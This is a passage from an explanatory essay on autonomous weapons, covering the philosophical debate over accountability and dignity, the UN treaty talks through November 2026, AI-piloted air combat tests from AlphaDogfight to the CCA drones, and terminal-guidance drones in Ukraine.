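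Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, reply that the problem can be solved if people explicitly accept responsibility at each step. Their stronger point is that the robot's rules can be inspected and do not change during a mission. Such a machine is closer to artillery than to a child soldier, and Sparrow accepts that a commander can answer for artillery. But their reply covers only the governor. The part of the robot that recognises targets would almost certainly have to learn from data, and it is the part most likely to make an unpredictable mistake.

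Other philosophers have proposed that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would give the victims' families a person to hold to account. But it may be unfair to punish a general for something she could neither foresee nor prevent, even if she agreed to it.

The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Sharkey quotes, say that trials are only one way to make armies obey the law. They think insisting on individual guilt could block machines that would save civilians. Sharkey answers that more civilians could die if nobody is accountable. Central Command disciplined nobody for the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, so having people in charge does not guarantee that one of them will answer for a death. Sparrow can accept this, because he objects to weapons that would make such cases normal.

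His argument would largely not apply to a perfect machine. Such a machine would commit no crimes, and a commander could reasonably be held responsible for the lawful deaths it caused because it would do what the commander had ordered.

### Dignity, and objections to a perfect machine

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) distinguishes whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions as well as a person from whether it should make them at all. He argues that it should not, however well it performs. In his view, the right to life includes a right not to be killed arbitrarily, and a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified. A computer can follow a rule, but it can't question whether the rule fits the case, as a judge or a soldier has a duty to do.

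Asaro's standard is demanding for people too, because the person who decides must have enough time, training and information, and must be accountable. Someone who approves a list of targets by pressing a button every few seconds would fail it, and the Patriot crew who had one minute to judge a symbol on a screen arguably would too.

One objection to Asaro's principle is that the dead might not care who decided to kill them. If a robot would kill 50 civilians in a campaign and soldiers would kill 100, following the principle would mean 50 more civilian deaths, and most of the people at risk would probably choose the robot. Asaro can answer that a right should hold even when violating it has good results, just as courts would refuse to convict by lottery even if a lottery were more accurate. Experiments cannot settle this disagreement because it is about ethics.

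Sparrow reached a similar view by a different argument in *Robots and respect* (2016). He accepts that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in limited settings, but still thinks that sending a machine to kill people expresses a lack of respect for them. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in an article with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), that using accepted weapons is no more respectful. An artillery crew firing at a map reference, for example, does not consider the particular people there. This is a powerful objection to singling out autonomous weapons, though it could also be a reason to worry more about artillery.

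Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz are concerned about the users of such systems as well as the victims. In *Crimes of Dispassion* they argue that killing through these systems becomes an authorised routine, which wears away the moral restraint of the people who run them. They also think the case for humane machines depends on an idealised picture of the technology. Arkin himself cites research on how distance lets people kill without feeling that they have killed someone, which helps their case. He takes this as a reason to restrain the technology with software, but handing the decision to software also moves people one step further from the killing.

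### Would wars become easier to start?

Leaders who can fight without losing soldiers may be more willing to fight. Asaro raises this danger, and Wagner (2014) argues in *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law* that autonomous weapons would make it politically easier to enter a war and to prolong one. In Arkin's own survey for the Army, 69 percent of respondents thought that robots would make wars easier to start. This result reflects only opinion, and the typical respondent was a young man who liked technology, but it suggests that the fear is not confined to people who dislike robots.

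Better robots make this problem worse. If robots halved the civilian deaths in each war but wars became twice as common, civilians would be no safer, and more soldiers on the other side would die.

The best reply is that the argument applies to anything that protects one's own troops, including body armour and remotely controlled aircraft. Few people think that armies should expose soldiers to danger to discourage politicians from going to war. Autonomy makes war easier still mainly when it lets a country fight on a larger scale than its supply of operators would allow. Some wars may also be worth making easier, such as an intervention to stop a genocide. The objection is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular weapon is acceptable, but it is a good reason for legislatures to keep control over decisions to go to war.

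Asaro also fears that machines could start wars that nobody chose. He compares such wars with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading drove American share prices down by about 9 percent within minutes. Two countries' machines might each follow sensible rules and still trigger each other's attacks before either government could intervene.

### The campaign for a treaty

Sharkey, Sparrow, Asaro and the physicist Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in September 2009 and called for talks on a ban. Human Rights Watch joined the cause in 2012, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would offend the "dictates of public conscience", a standard from the Martens Clause in the laws of war. In 2013 a coalition of campaigners launched Stop Killer Robots. Arkin thought an outright ban premature. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*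 he proposed introducing the weapons carefully and gradually instead.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. A week of talks in December 2021 produced only a decision to keep talking, according to Nezavisne novine's *Diplomate u Ženevi bez dogovora o ograničenju robota ubica*. Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a new treaty.

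In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a binding treaty by 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots* (2023) describes the proposed treaty as banning autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and restricting the rest. This ban is narrower than the one Asaro wants, and it might allow, within limits, a machine that reliably did what Arkin hoped for.

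The deadline came at a conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be binding, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, was among those that backed or were open to a binding protocol, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported.

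The United States did not support binding rules. Russia went further and slowed the talks by objecting to the rules of procedure, which forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

After 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The agreement extends their work on a possible text by two years and leaves open whether any rules would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, calling the result a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass was half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

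Some observers and former officers now want willing countries to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no single state could block them. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty, and both would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons.

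## Artificial pilots in air combat tests

Arkin's software checked whether a robot had permission to fire and left the fighting to another program. Air combat is the most direct test of a program that fights, because a machine and a trained pilot can do the same job against each other until one loses. In 2005 General Jumper was willing to hand air-to-air combat to a machine once it could fight as well as the best pilots. In 2020 a program won all five simulated fights against an expert F-16 pilot.

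To win a fight in the air, a pilot has to react quickly, fly the aircraft close to its limits, judge when to attack and when to leave, and cope with events nobody planned for. Machines clearly react faster than people, but the evidence that they perform better gets much weaker towards the end of this list.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 DARPA set up a contest to find out whether software could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. The contest was a cheap first step in Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme that would later put the software into real aircraft. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the events, which *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes from the organisers' side. The eight teams included Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms company, and Heron Systems, which had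 30 employees according to TWZ's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020). In August 2020 Heron's program beat the other finalists and then fought a human pilot.

The rules turned the dogfight into a game with a simple score. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain the rules and Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second. Two simulated F-16s fought for at most five minutes. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

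(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500,

so a shot from 500 feet did harm twice as fast as one from 1,750 feet. An aircraft that went below 1,000 feet lost. There were no missiles, and the simulator did not model individual bullets. At 3,000 feet the cone is only about 105 feet across, roughly twice the length of an F-16, so the game rewarded very exact pointing.

The human pilot, call sign "Banger", belonged to the District of Columbia Air National Guard. Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently finished the Air Force's course for weapons instructors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The two sides fought from five starting positions. Heron's program won all five rounds in under two minutes, Pressman (2020) reported in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*.

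The program was better at this game than Banger, since an equally skilled opponent would win five rounds in a row only once in 32 attempts. Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5-0, but the sample of pilots is still tiny.

### Learning by trial and reward

Both programs used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, guided by rewards. Fifty times a second, Lockheed Martin's program received numbers describing the two aircraft, such as their positions, speeds and headings, and responded by setting the controls and the throttle. An untrained program's moves are more or less random. When a move leads to a reward, the training software adjusts the neural network to make similar moves more likely in similar situations. People don't have to label the correct moves, unlike when they train a network to name the objects in photographs.

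An untrained program rewarded only for damaging its opponent has almost nothing to learn from, because it rarely keeps its aircraft's nose pointed at the opponent long enough to do any damage. Lockheed Martin's engineers therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps, such as getting behind the opponent, and penalties for flying too low. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the fights, and the engineers adjusted the rewards until the behaviour looked right. They trained one program to stay behind the opponent and two to shoot from any side, one more cautiously than the other. A fourth program switched between the three up to ten times a second.

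Some of the pilots' experience thus reached the software through the rewards. DeMay and colleagues point out that such hints can encourage unwanted behaviour and prevent the program from discovering better tactics. Their own laboratory mostly trained its programs by starting with easy fights and gradually making them harder.

A program also needs good opponents to train against. In self-play, it fights earlier copies of itself, and once it beats them often enough, a copy of the improved version joins those opponents. Lockheed Martin's program trained against 30 other opponents as well. Training one of its three specialised programs took up to a month on a computer with eight graphics processors.

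*AI Versus Ace* reports that Heron practiced 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to about 12 years of combat experience. Both figures can be right only if a dogfight lasts a tenth of a second, so 4 billion is probably the number of decisions the program made. Twelve years of non-stop flying is still about 105,000 hours, around 50 times what Banger had flown.

The comparison makes Heron's program look better than it should, though, because the program had practised a single game, while Banger had spent many of those hours learning other things, including how to land. But the result does supply a step missing from the 2005 roadmap's idea of downloading experience, because the first aircraft can get its skill from a simulator.

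### Speed, aim and perfect information

Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent and stay there. Heron's program won by turning to face its opponent and firing as the two aircraft flew at each other, a difficult shot that pilots do not normally take, according to GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute that entered a competing program.

The head-on shot suits a machine because it leaves so little time for corrections. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 400 knots each close at about 1,350 feet per second, so they cross the whole firing zone, from 3,000 feet down to 500, in less than two seconds. A person who takes a fifth of a second to react can make at most nine corrections in that time, while a program that acts 50 times a second can make more than 90. Pilots also have a good reason to avoid the shot in training, because a small mistake could kill both of them, whereas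 a program in a simulator would only lose the round.

Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who commentated on the final, called the program's aiming "superhuman". He also cautioned that it had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in a real fight (Aviation Today, 2020). According to Lockheed Martin's description of the simulator, every program received the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor errors. A real pilot has to find the other aircraft, keep it in sight over a shoulder and guess from the angle of its wings what it will do.

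The organisers tried to make the contest fair by working with current and former pilots to develop Banger's virtual-reality display, which showed information meant to match what the program received. But a person has to read a gauge, while a program gets the number directly. GTRI noted that fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality. Banger also could not feel the aircraft move. The simulation may have favoured Banger in one way, because it did not reproduce the exhausting force of a hard turn in a real F-16, which presses pilots into their seats with up to nine times their normal weight.

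DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, replied to such doubts by saying that the trials were about increasing trust in AI, whoever won. The goal was reasonable but did not address Mock's criticism. The final showed that software reacts and aims faster than a person when it knows exactly where the target is, but it gave pilots little reason to trust software that would have to find the target first.

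### Why simulated skill can fail in the air

A program trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes. Real air is turbulent, engines respond a little late, and no computer model describes a particular aircraft exactly. If a winning move depends on timing, a small error can make it fail.

Lockheed Martin's team encountered a version of this problem on the ground. When they moved the trained program to a computer with a different type of graphics chip, its outputs changed by about one part in a million, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. The program made 50 decisions a second, and the tiny differences accumulated until they turned some wins into losses and some losses into wins. The program was not necessarily worse on the new chip, but its behaviour had changed in ways the team could not predict. They solved the problem by dropping the last digits from the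 numbers the program used in training.

A simulator differs from a real aircraft by much more than one part in a million. Engineers can prepare a program for this difference by varying the simulated weather, weights and delays, so that the program cannot rely on any one version of the simulation being right, but they must still fly it in a real aircraft to find out whether they varied the right things.

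### The X-62A flights

In December 2022 DARPA and the Air Force put the AI software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California that can imitate other aircraft. At first the X-62A flew against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported some differences between the live flights and the simulator but no major problems. The X-62A had made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

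The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. They retrained the programs daily and loaded the new versions overnight for the next morning's flight, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. This is quite close to the "post-flight download" of 2005, except that a team of engineers had to work out what to learn from each flight.

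In September 2023 software flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres, to build confidence in its safety, and then attacked. The aircraft passed nose to nose, came within 2,000 feet of each other and reached 1,200 miles an hour, which was probably their combined closing speed. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor the software and switch between programs, but they never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

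These flights are good evidence that software trained largely in simulation can fly a real fighter hard without losing control, but weaker evidence that it is safe. Even if the pilots took over on none of the 21 flights, testers could be 95 percent confident only that pilots would take over on fewer than about one flight in seven. The engineers also kept changing the software, which makes even that figure doubtful.

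DARPA and the Air Force did not announce who won the fights. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024. In *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, Copp (2024) reported that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots. It is hard to judge how significant this is without the scores or the rules of each fight. The aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet, which suggests that the software could not repeat the point-blank shots of 2020. It may have won by flying better, which would be a more impressive result than the AlphaDogfight final.

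Kendall said after his flight that he would trust the software to decide whether to fire. The flight was a public demonstration, but it could not show whether the software would pick the right target, because everyone already knew which aircraft was the opponent.

### Fighting beyond visual range

Most air combat is now fought with missiles, often before the pilots can see each other. Such distances make judgment more important and reaction speed less so. A pilot who fires early may waste the missile, because the target has time to turn and run, while a pilot who waits may be shot at first. After firing, the pilot wants to turn away from any missile fired in return but may need to keep tracking the target to guide their own.

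Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the aircraft maker Saab and the German company Helsing made three flights in Sweden in which a program named Centaur controlled a Gripen E fighter. According to Helsing's 2025 press release, Centaur had learned by self-play. On the third flight, it faced a crewed Gripen D, using target data from the Gripen E's own sensors. Centaur manoeuvred into position and signalled to the pilot when to fire, but the weapons were simulated, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*.

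The tests addressed part of Mock's objection because Centaur used sensor data from a real aircraft instead of perfect information. Saab also changed the mission conditions and withheld some essential data to see how Centaur would adapt, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* reports that the companies present Centaur as an aid to the pilot, not a replacement. But the division of work was unusual, because Centaur flew the aircraft and judged when to shoot, while the pilot was left to decide whether to follow its advice.

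The American tests took a similar step in April 2026, when the X-62A used an infrared sensor to follow a T-38 training jet. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that the software made 27 interceptions in eight flights, with a safety pilot aboard. Infrared data is noisy and often incomplete, so this is a considerable advance on a simulator that supplies the opponent's position. However, an interception is easier than a fight if the target is not trying hard to escape. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel series of flights in which the Air Force tested stricter rules to keep the software within limits that its users had set.

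The tests show that software can judge distances and timing well enough to fly a useful attack against one aircraft. They show very little about how it would handle larger decisions, such as whether to break off because a second enemy may be waiting, or whether an unidentified aircraft is an enemy. The Patriot shootdowns happened because aircraft were misidentified, and faster manoeuvring would not have prevented them.

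### The unexpected

Simulator designers do not know how an enemy will jam radar in a future war. Self-play can produce surprising tactics, but only within the simulator's rules, so it will not reveal a weapon that the simulator does not contain.

Self-play can also leave a program with unexpected weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games. He used a plan that other researchers had found by training a second program to look for weaknesses. The Go program was far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but it did not detect that its opponent was slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, which a decent human player would have noticed. It had trained against earlier copies of itself, which had the same weakness and so never exploited it. A dogfighting program could have a similar weakness that appears only when an enemy looks for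 it. People and other programs can search for such weaknesses before the enemy does, but they cannot be sure of finding them all.

Human pilots have blind spots too, and an enemy can surprise a whole air force that has trained the same way. But each pilot has somewhat different experience, so a trick that fools one may fail on the next. Identical software in 500 aircraft would have the same weakness in every one. Once engineers had a fix, they could install it everywhere overnight, much faster than retraining 500 people.

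On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's new combat drones, crashed shortly after take-off because its autopilot had miscalculated its weight and centre of gravity, according to Ryan in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reported that the fault was in a new autopilot that General Atomics, the drone's maker, had developed for high performance. The software that chooses tactics was not involved. A pilot aboard might have felt that something was wrong, though perhaps not in time to save the aircraft. General Atomics changed the software, and flights resumed the following month.

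### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The lost drone was a prototype for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the Air Force's programme for jet-powered drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered two types into production, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril. It wants more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). In September it added a target of at least 500 in service by 2032 and named the two types Vengeance and Fury. Northrop Grumman flew another type, the YFQ-48A, in October.

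The Air Force plans to buy far more aircraft than it has money for. Each CCA costs about $20 million without mission equipment, Defense Daily reported in *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*, so 500 would cost at least $10 billion. For fiscal year 2027, the Air Force has asked Congress for $1.37 billion for further development and $996.5 million to buy the first aircraft, enough for about 50 at that price. Congress had not approved the full-year budget by the end of November, and a temporary law keeps spending largely at the previous year's level until 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032*.

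The Air Force is buying the tactical software separately from the aircraft. Six companies may compete for the work over six years, and three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, have started on the first of two six-month rounds. In 2021 Shield AI bought Heron Systems, which made the program that beat Banger. The Air Force plans to choose one main supplier by summer 2027 and will pay the full licence fee only if the software proves useful in combat.

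A government-owned standard is supposed to let the same software run on different makers' aircraft. This should make it easier to replace a bad artificial pilot than to replace the aircraft. But a program that has learned to fight in one type of aircraft will still need testing in another, because the two types turn and accelerate differently.

AVweb's *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032* quotes Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, who expects the drones to "perform many of the missions that manned fighters currently execute". General Kenneth Wilsbach, the chief of staff, says the first batch is for air-to-air combat. The new plan revives part of the Pentagon's 2005 timetable, several years late, but this time the Air Force plans to keep crewed fighters in the same formations. The drones would carry extra missiles and sensors and take on the risks that commanders least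 want pilots to take.

### Who gives the order to fire

On 15 July 2026 a Fury fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. It was the first missile fired by a CCA. Mark Shushnar, the Anduril executive responsible for autonomous aircraft, said the company's software took in the target's track, an operator ordered the attack, and the aircraft fired, according to 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile* (2026). New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that the operator was on the ground.

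*YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that in late November a Vengeance fired the same kind of missile from an internal bay, which helps hide an aircraft from radar. Other countries had already fired missiles from similar drones. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 destroyed a real target drone with an AIM-120, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026). That test was more demanding than the Fury's because the missile had to hit a target.

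In DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the Air Force promises that the decision to release a weapon will remain "exclusively with a human operator". General Dale White, who oversees the programme, says in the same release that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person orders each attack and the software does everything before and after the order. They would conflict if "parameters" came to mean a description of acceptable targets and no one had to approve each shot. The software would need little change to work that way, since it can already do the other steps.

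For now a human approves every attack, but that person may know much less about the target than a Reaper crew, who can watch a truck on video for hours. In long-range air combat, the target is usually a symbol on a display, as it was for the Patriot crews, and the pilot may have only seconds to judge it. An F-22 pilot has already controlled a Fury from the cockpit. In a real fight, that pilot would have to supervise one or more drones while flying the F-22 and avoiding enemy missiles. A drone that waits for approval may lose its chance to shoot, so the pilot will be under pressure to trust the software's choice of target. The published tests provide the least evidence on this part of the job.

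## Drones that finish attacks without an operator in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have attacked with cheap drones that fly once and explode. A human pilot usually chooses the target, but on a growing number of these drones software flies the last part of the attack. This software, called terminal guidance, keeps an object in the middle of a camera's picture and steers towards it, even after the pilot has lost contact with the drone. It is much simpler than the programs that flew fighters for DARPA and Saab.

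The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, typically a small aircraft with four propellers. Its pilot steers it by watching live video from a camera in its nose.

### How jamming made autonomy urgent

In Ukraine the radio link is often the weakest part of a drone, although the US Air Force had assumed in 2009 that robust communications would let people supervise aircraft from afar. A jammer drowns out the drone's signals by broadcasting more powerful ones on the same frequencies. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by CSIS, a Washington research organisation, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres and use larger ones to cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings block the signal too,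 so a pilot can lose contact with the drone as it descends towards its target.

Even a working link to the operator can be too slow for attacks on moving targets. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck driving at 40 km/h travels 22 to 33 metres.

Terminal guidance is practical because the software often has to control the drone without an operator for only a short time. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds. Following a truck for that long is a far smaller task than the one the Pentagon's planners wanted a brain-like computer to do.

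Some American drones were poorly suited to this war. Skydio, a Californian manufacturer, designed its X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with places like Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, where there was little jamming. The X2 used fixed frequencies, and Russian jammers cut its communications so often that the company's reputation in Ukraine suffered.

Guidance software was slow to make a difference. Breaking Defense reported in early 2024 that neither side's AI-assisted drones had made a measurable impact after more than four months at the front. An independent analysis suggested that the Russians had switched off the AI feature on the Lancet, their best-known attack drone. That year Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built. According to the Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026), by August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry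 counted more than 70 systems based on AI and computer vision in use and wanted such software on every front-line drone.

### One attack, step by step

Drone makers told CSIS that VGI-9 was among the most widely used guidance systems in Ukraine. The table traces the flight of an FPV drone with VGI-9 as it goes to attack a truck.

| Stage | What the pilot does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
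| Launch | Enters a PIN and takes off | Unlocks the targeting function |
| Flight | Steers by live video | Displays the strength of the signal and the interference |
| Jammed area on the way | Switches on cruise control | Holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through |
| Search | Looks for a target | Enlarges part of the picture |
| Target choice | Decides to attack the truck | Nothing |
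| Lock-on | Activates the lock | Takes over the steering |
| Loss of the link | Can no longer do anything | Keeps following the truck |
| Impact | Waits | Flies into the truck |

If the link to the drone holds throughout the attack, the pilot can still adjust the aim slightly with a control stick, for instance towards the thinnest armour on a tank. If the link fails, nobody can call off the attack, even if a bus pulls up beside the target. American policy groups this drone with "fire and forget" missiles because a person picked the target.

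The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a similar system, consisting of a camera and a small computer, for about $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One program follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves. Volunteers have cut the cost of AI targeting to about $25 per drone, according to the US Army War College's War Room (2025).

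Russia has put similar software on the Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that reportedly cost about $300 in its simplest form. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) explains that this software follows a moving object that stands out from its background and cannot distinguish a tank from a lorry. This is acceptable only if a person has already identified the target.

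### Hit rates and who reported them

The best-known figures come from the 2025 CSIS study, also by Kateryna Bondar, who relied on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers. The Kyiv Independent reports another figure from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, who called it a preliminary result from one brigade.

| Origin of the figures | Hits without guidance | Hits with guidance |
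|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and companies, to CSIS, 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Front-line operators, to CSIS, 2025 | 10–15%, or 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | no figure |
| The Fourth Law, one brigade | 20% | 80% |

Almost everyone who supplied these numbers had a stake in them. Azhnyuk sells guidance modules. Ukrainian officials want foreign partners to invest in their drone industry, and Bondar once advised the Ukrainian government, as Breaking Defense (2025) noted. CSIS states that the study had no direct sponsor. Several of Bondar's interviewees agreed on the figures, but they work in the same small industry and may have been repeating the same estimate.

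The figures also do not come from a controlled test. Pilots may save guided drones for important targets, which are often the best protected, or use them mainly where they expect an easy lock. The software's advantage looks larger against the average pilot than it would against an expert, who already hits 30 to 50 percent of the time. A hit means only that the drone landed within a "reasonable radius", so an expert who strikes a tank's engine may do more damage than software that strikes its side, even though both count as hits.

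An army could be right to buy the companies' modules even if it distrusts their figures for hit rates, because a module costs much less than a drone. Suppose that an FPV drone costs $500 and hits 12 percent of the time. The army then needs about eight drones for each hit, at a cost of nearly $4,200. If a $100 module raised the hit rate to 75 percent, each hit would cost $800, but the module would pay for itself even if the rate rose only to 14.4 percent.

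Other evidence doesn't depend on the manufacturers. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video, intercepted by Russian forces, from a Ukrainian FPV drone that kept its lock and continued the attack after losing its signal. In November 2025, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that he had hit a tank he could not have hit without guidance. The Reuters report, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, describes jamming as ubiquitous at the front. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* adds that the target was about 20 kilometres away and only appeared to be a tank.

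A soldier named Bohdan, whose unit had tried AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. VGI-9, however, can supposedly hit targets moving at 80 km/h. Both claims could be true, because a car on an open road is easier to follow than one that bounces in and out of sight.

### Keeping the operator on a cable or a satellite link

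Terminal guidance is one way to counter jamming. Another is to control the drone through a thin glass fibre-optic cable that it unreels as it flies. The cable carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away if a bus pulls up beside the target.

Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's committee on artificial intelligence, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine had concentrated on targeting software while Russia took the simpler approach of attaching fibre-optic cables to drones and mass-producing them. He thought cables had proved far more effective. Ukraine has since adopted them too. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth.

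The cable's weight reduces the explosives and batteries a drone can carry and shortens its flight. But the cable allows tactics that are hard to manage by radio. Russian crews land fibre-optic drones beside Ukrainian supply roads and activate them when a vehicle approaches, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*.

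A drone controlled by cable still needs a pilot for the whole flight, so the cable saves no labour. The National Guard's choice suggests that its most pressing problem was the control link rather than a shortage of pilots.

Cables are impractical over long distances, so both sides use other links. Ukraine's 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment flies a heavy attack drone, the Zozulia, by satellite internet. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes a crew assembling and launching the aircraft in southern Ukraine, while its pilot can be in a control room anywhere in the country. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has put cameras and mesh networks on long-range drones that attack Kyiv. In a mesh network, each drone relays the others' signals, so the group can stay in contact even if some links fail.

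### How many people a drone unit needs

The Yasni Ochi unit of Ukraine's 23rd Mechanized Brigade had 150 people when it fought near Avdiivka, almost as many as a single Predator patrol requires. According to Lawfare, the unit reportedly killed or wounded 1,500 Russian soldiers in six months, or ten for each member, though the casualty figure is hard to check.

Long-range attacks need many people who never touch the drone. Ukraine's Lyutyi can fly to oil refineries more than 1,200 kilometres away along a route with over 1,000 waypoints. One operator told CSIS that analysts he had never met gave him a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. In 2025 the drone flew parts of the route by itself, but an operator generally controlled the final approach, which is the part that FPV software automates.

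Automatic guidance has shortened some of the training. An FPV pilot has to control the drone's tilt, turn and power by hand, which takes many hours of practice. Soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS. They still need other skills, and Project Archangel, a Russian volunteer network with training centres in about 20 cities, runs courses of two to three months that also cover tactics and defence against enemy drones. A pilot who has learned only the automatic mode will also be the least prepared when the lock fails, a problem Bainbridge described in control rooms.

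Russia's best-known drone unit, Rubicon, also uses its pilots as instructors. The Russian defence ministry created it in 2024, partly from volunteer formations, and sends its operators to set up local schools at the front. Ukrainian units noticed Russian drone tactics suddenly improve where Rubicon appeared. Rubicon's instructors keep fighting, whereas the US Air Force had struggled to spare experienced crews for teaching.

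So far, autonomy seems to have raised the success of each crew more than it has reduced the number of crews. If guidance lifts the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, a pilot needs a fifth as many flights for each hit. But the pilot still flies one drone at a time, and commanders can use the saved flights to attack more targets. Russia expects to need a million civilian and military specialists in unmanned aircraft by 2030, which suggests it does not expect software to replace them soon.

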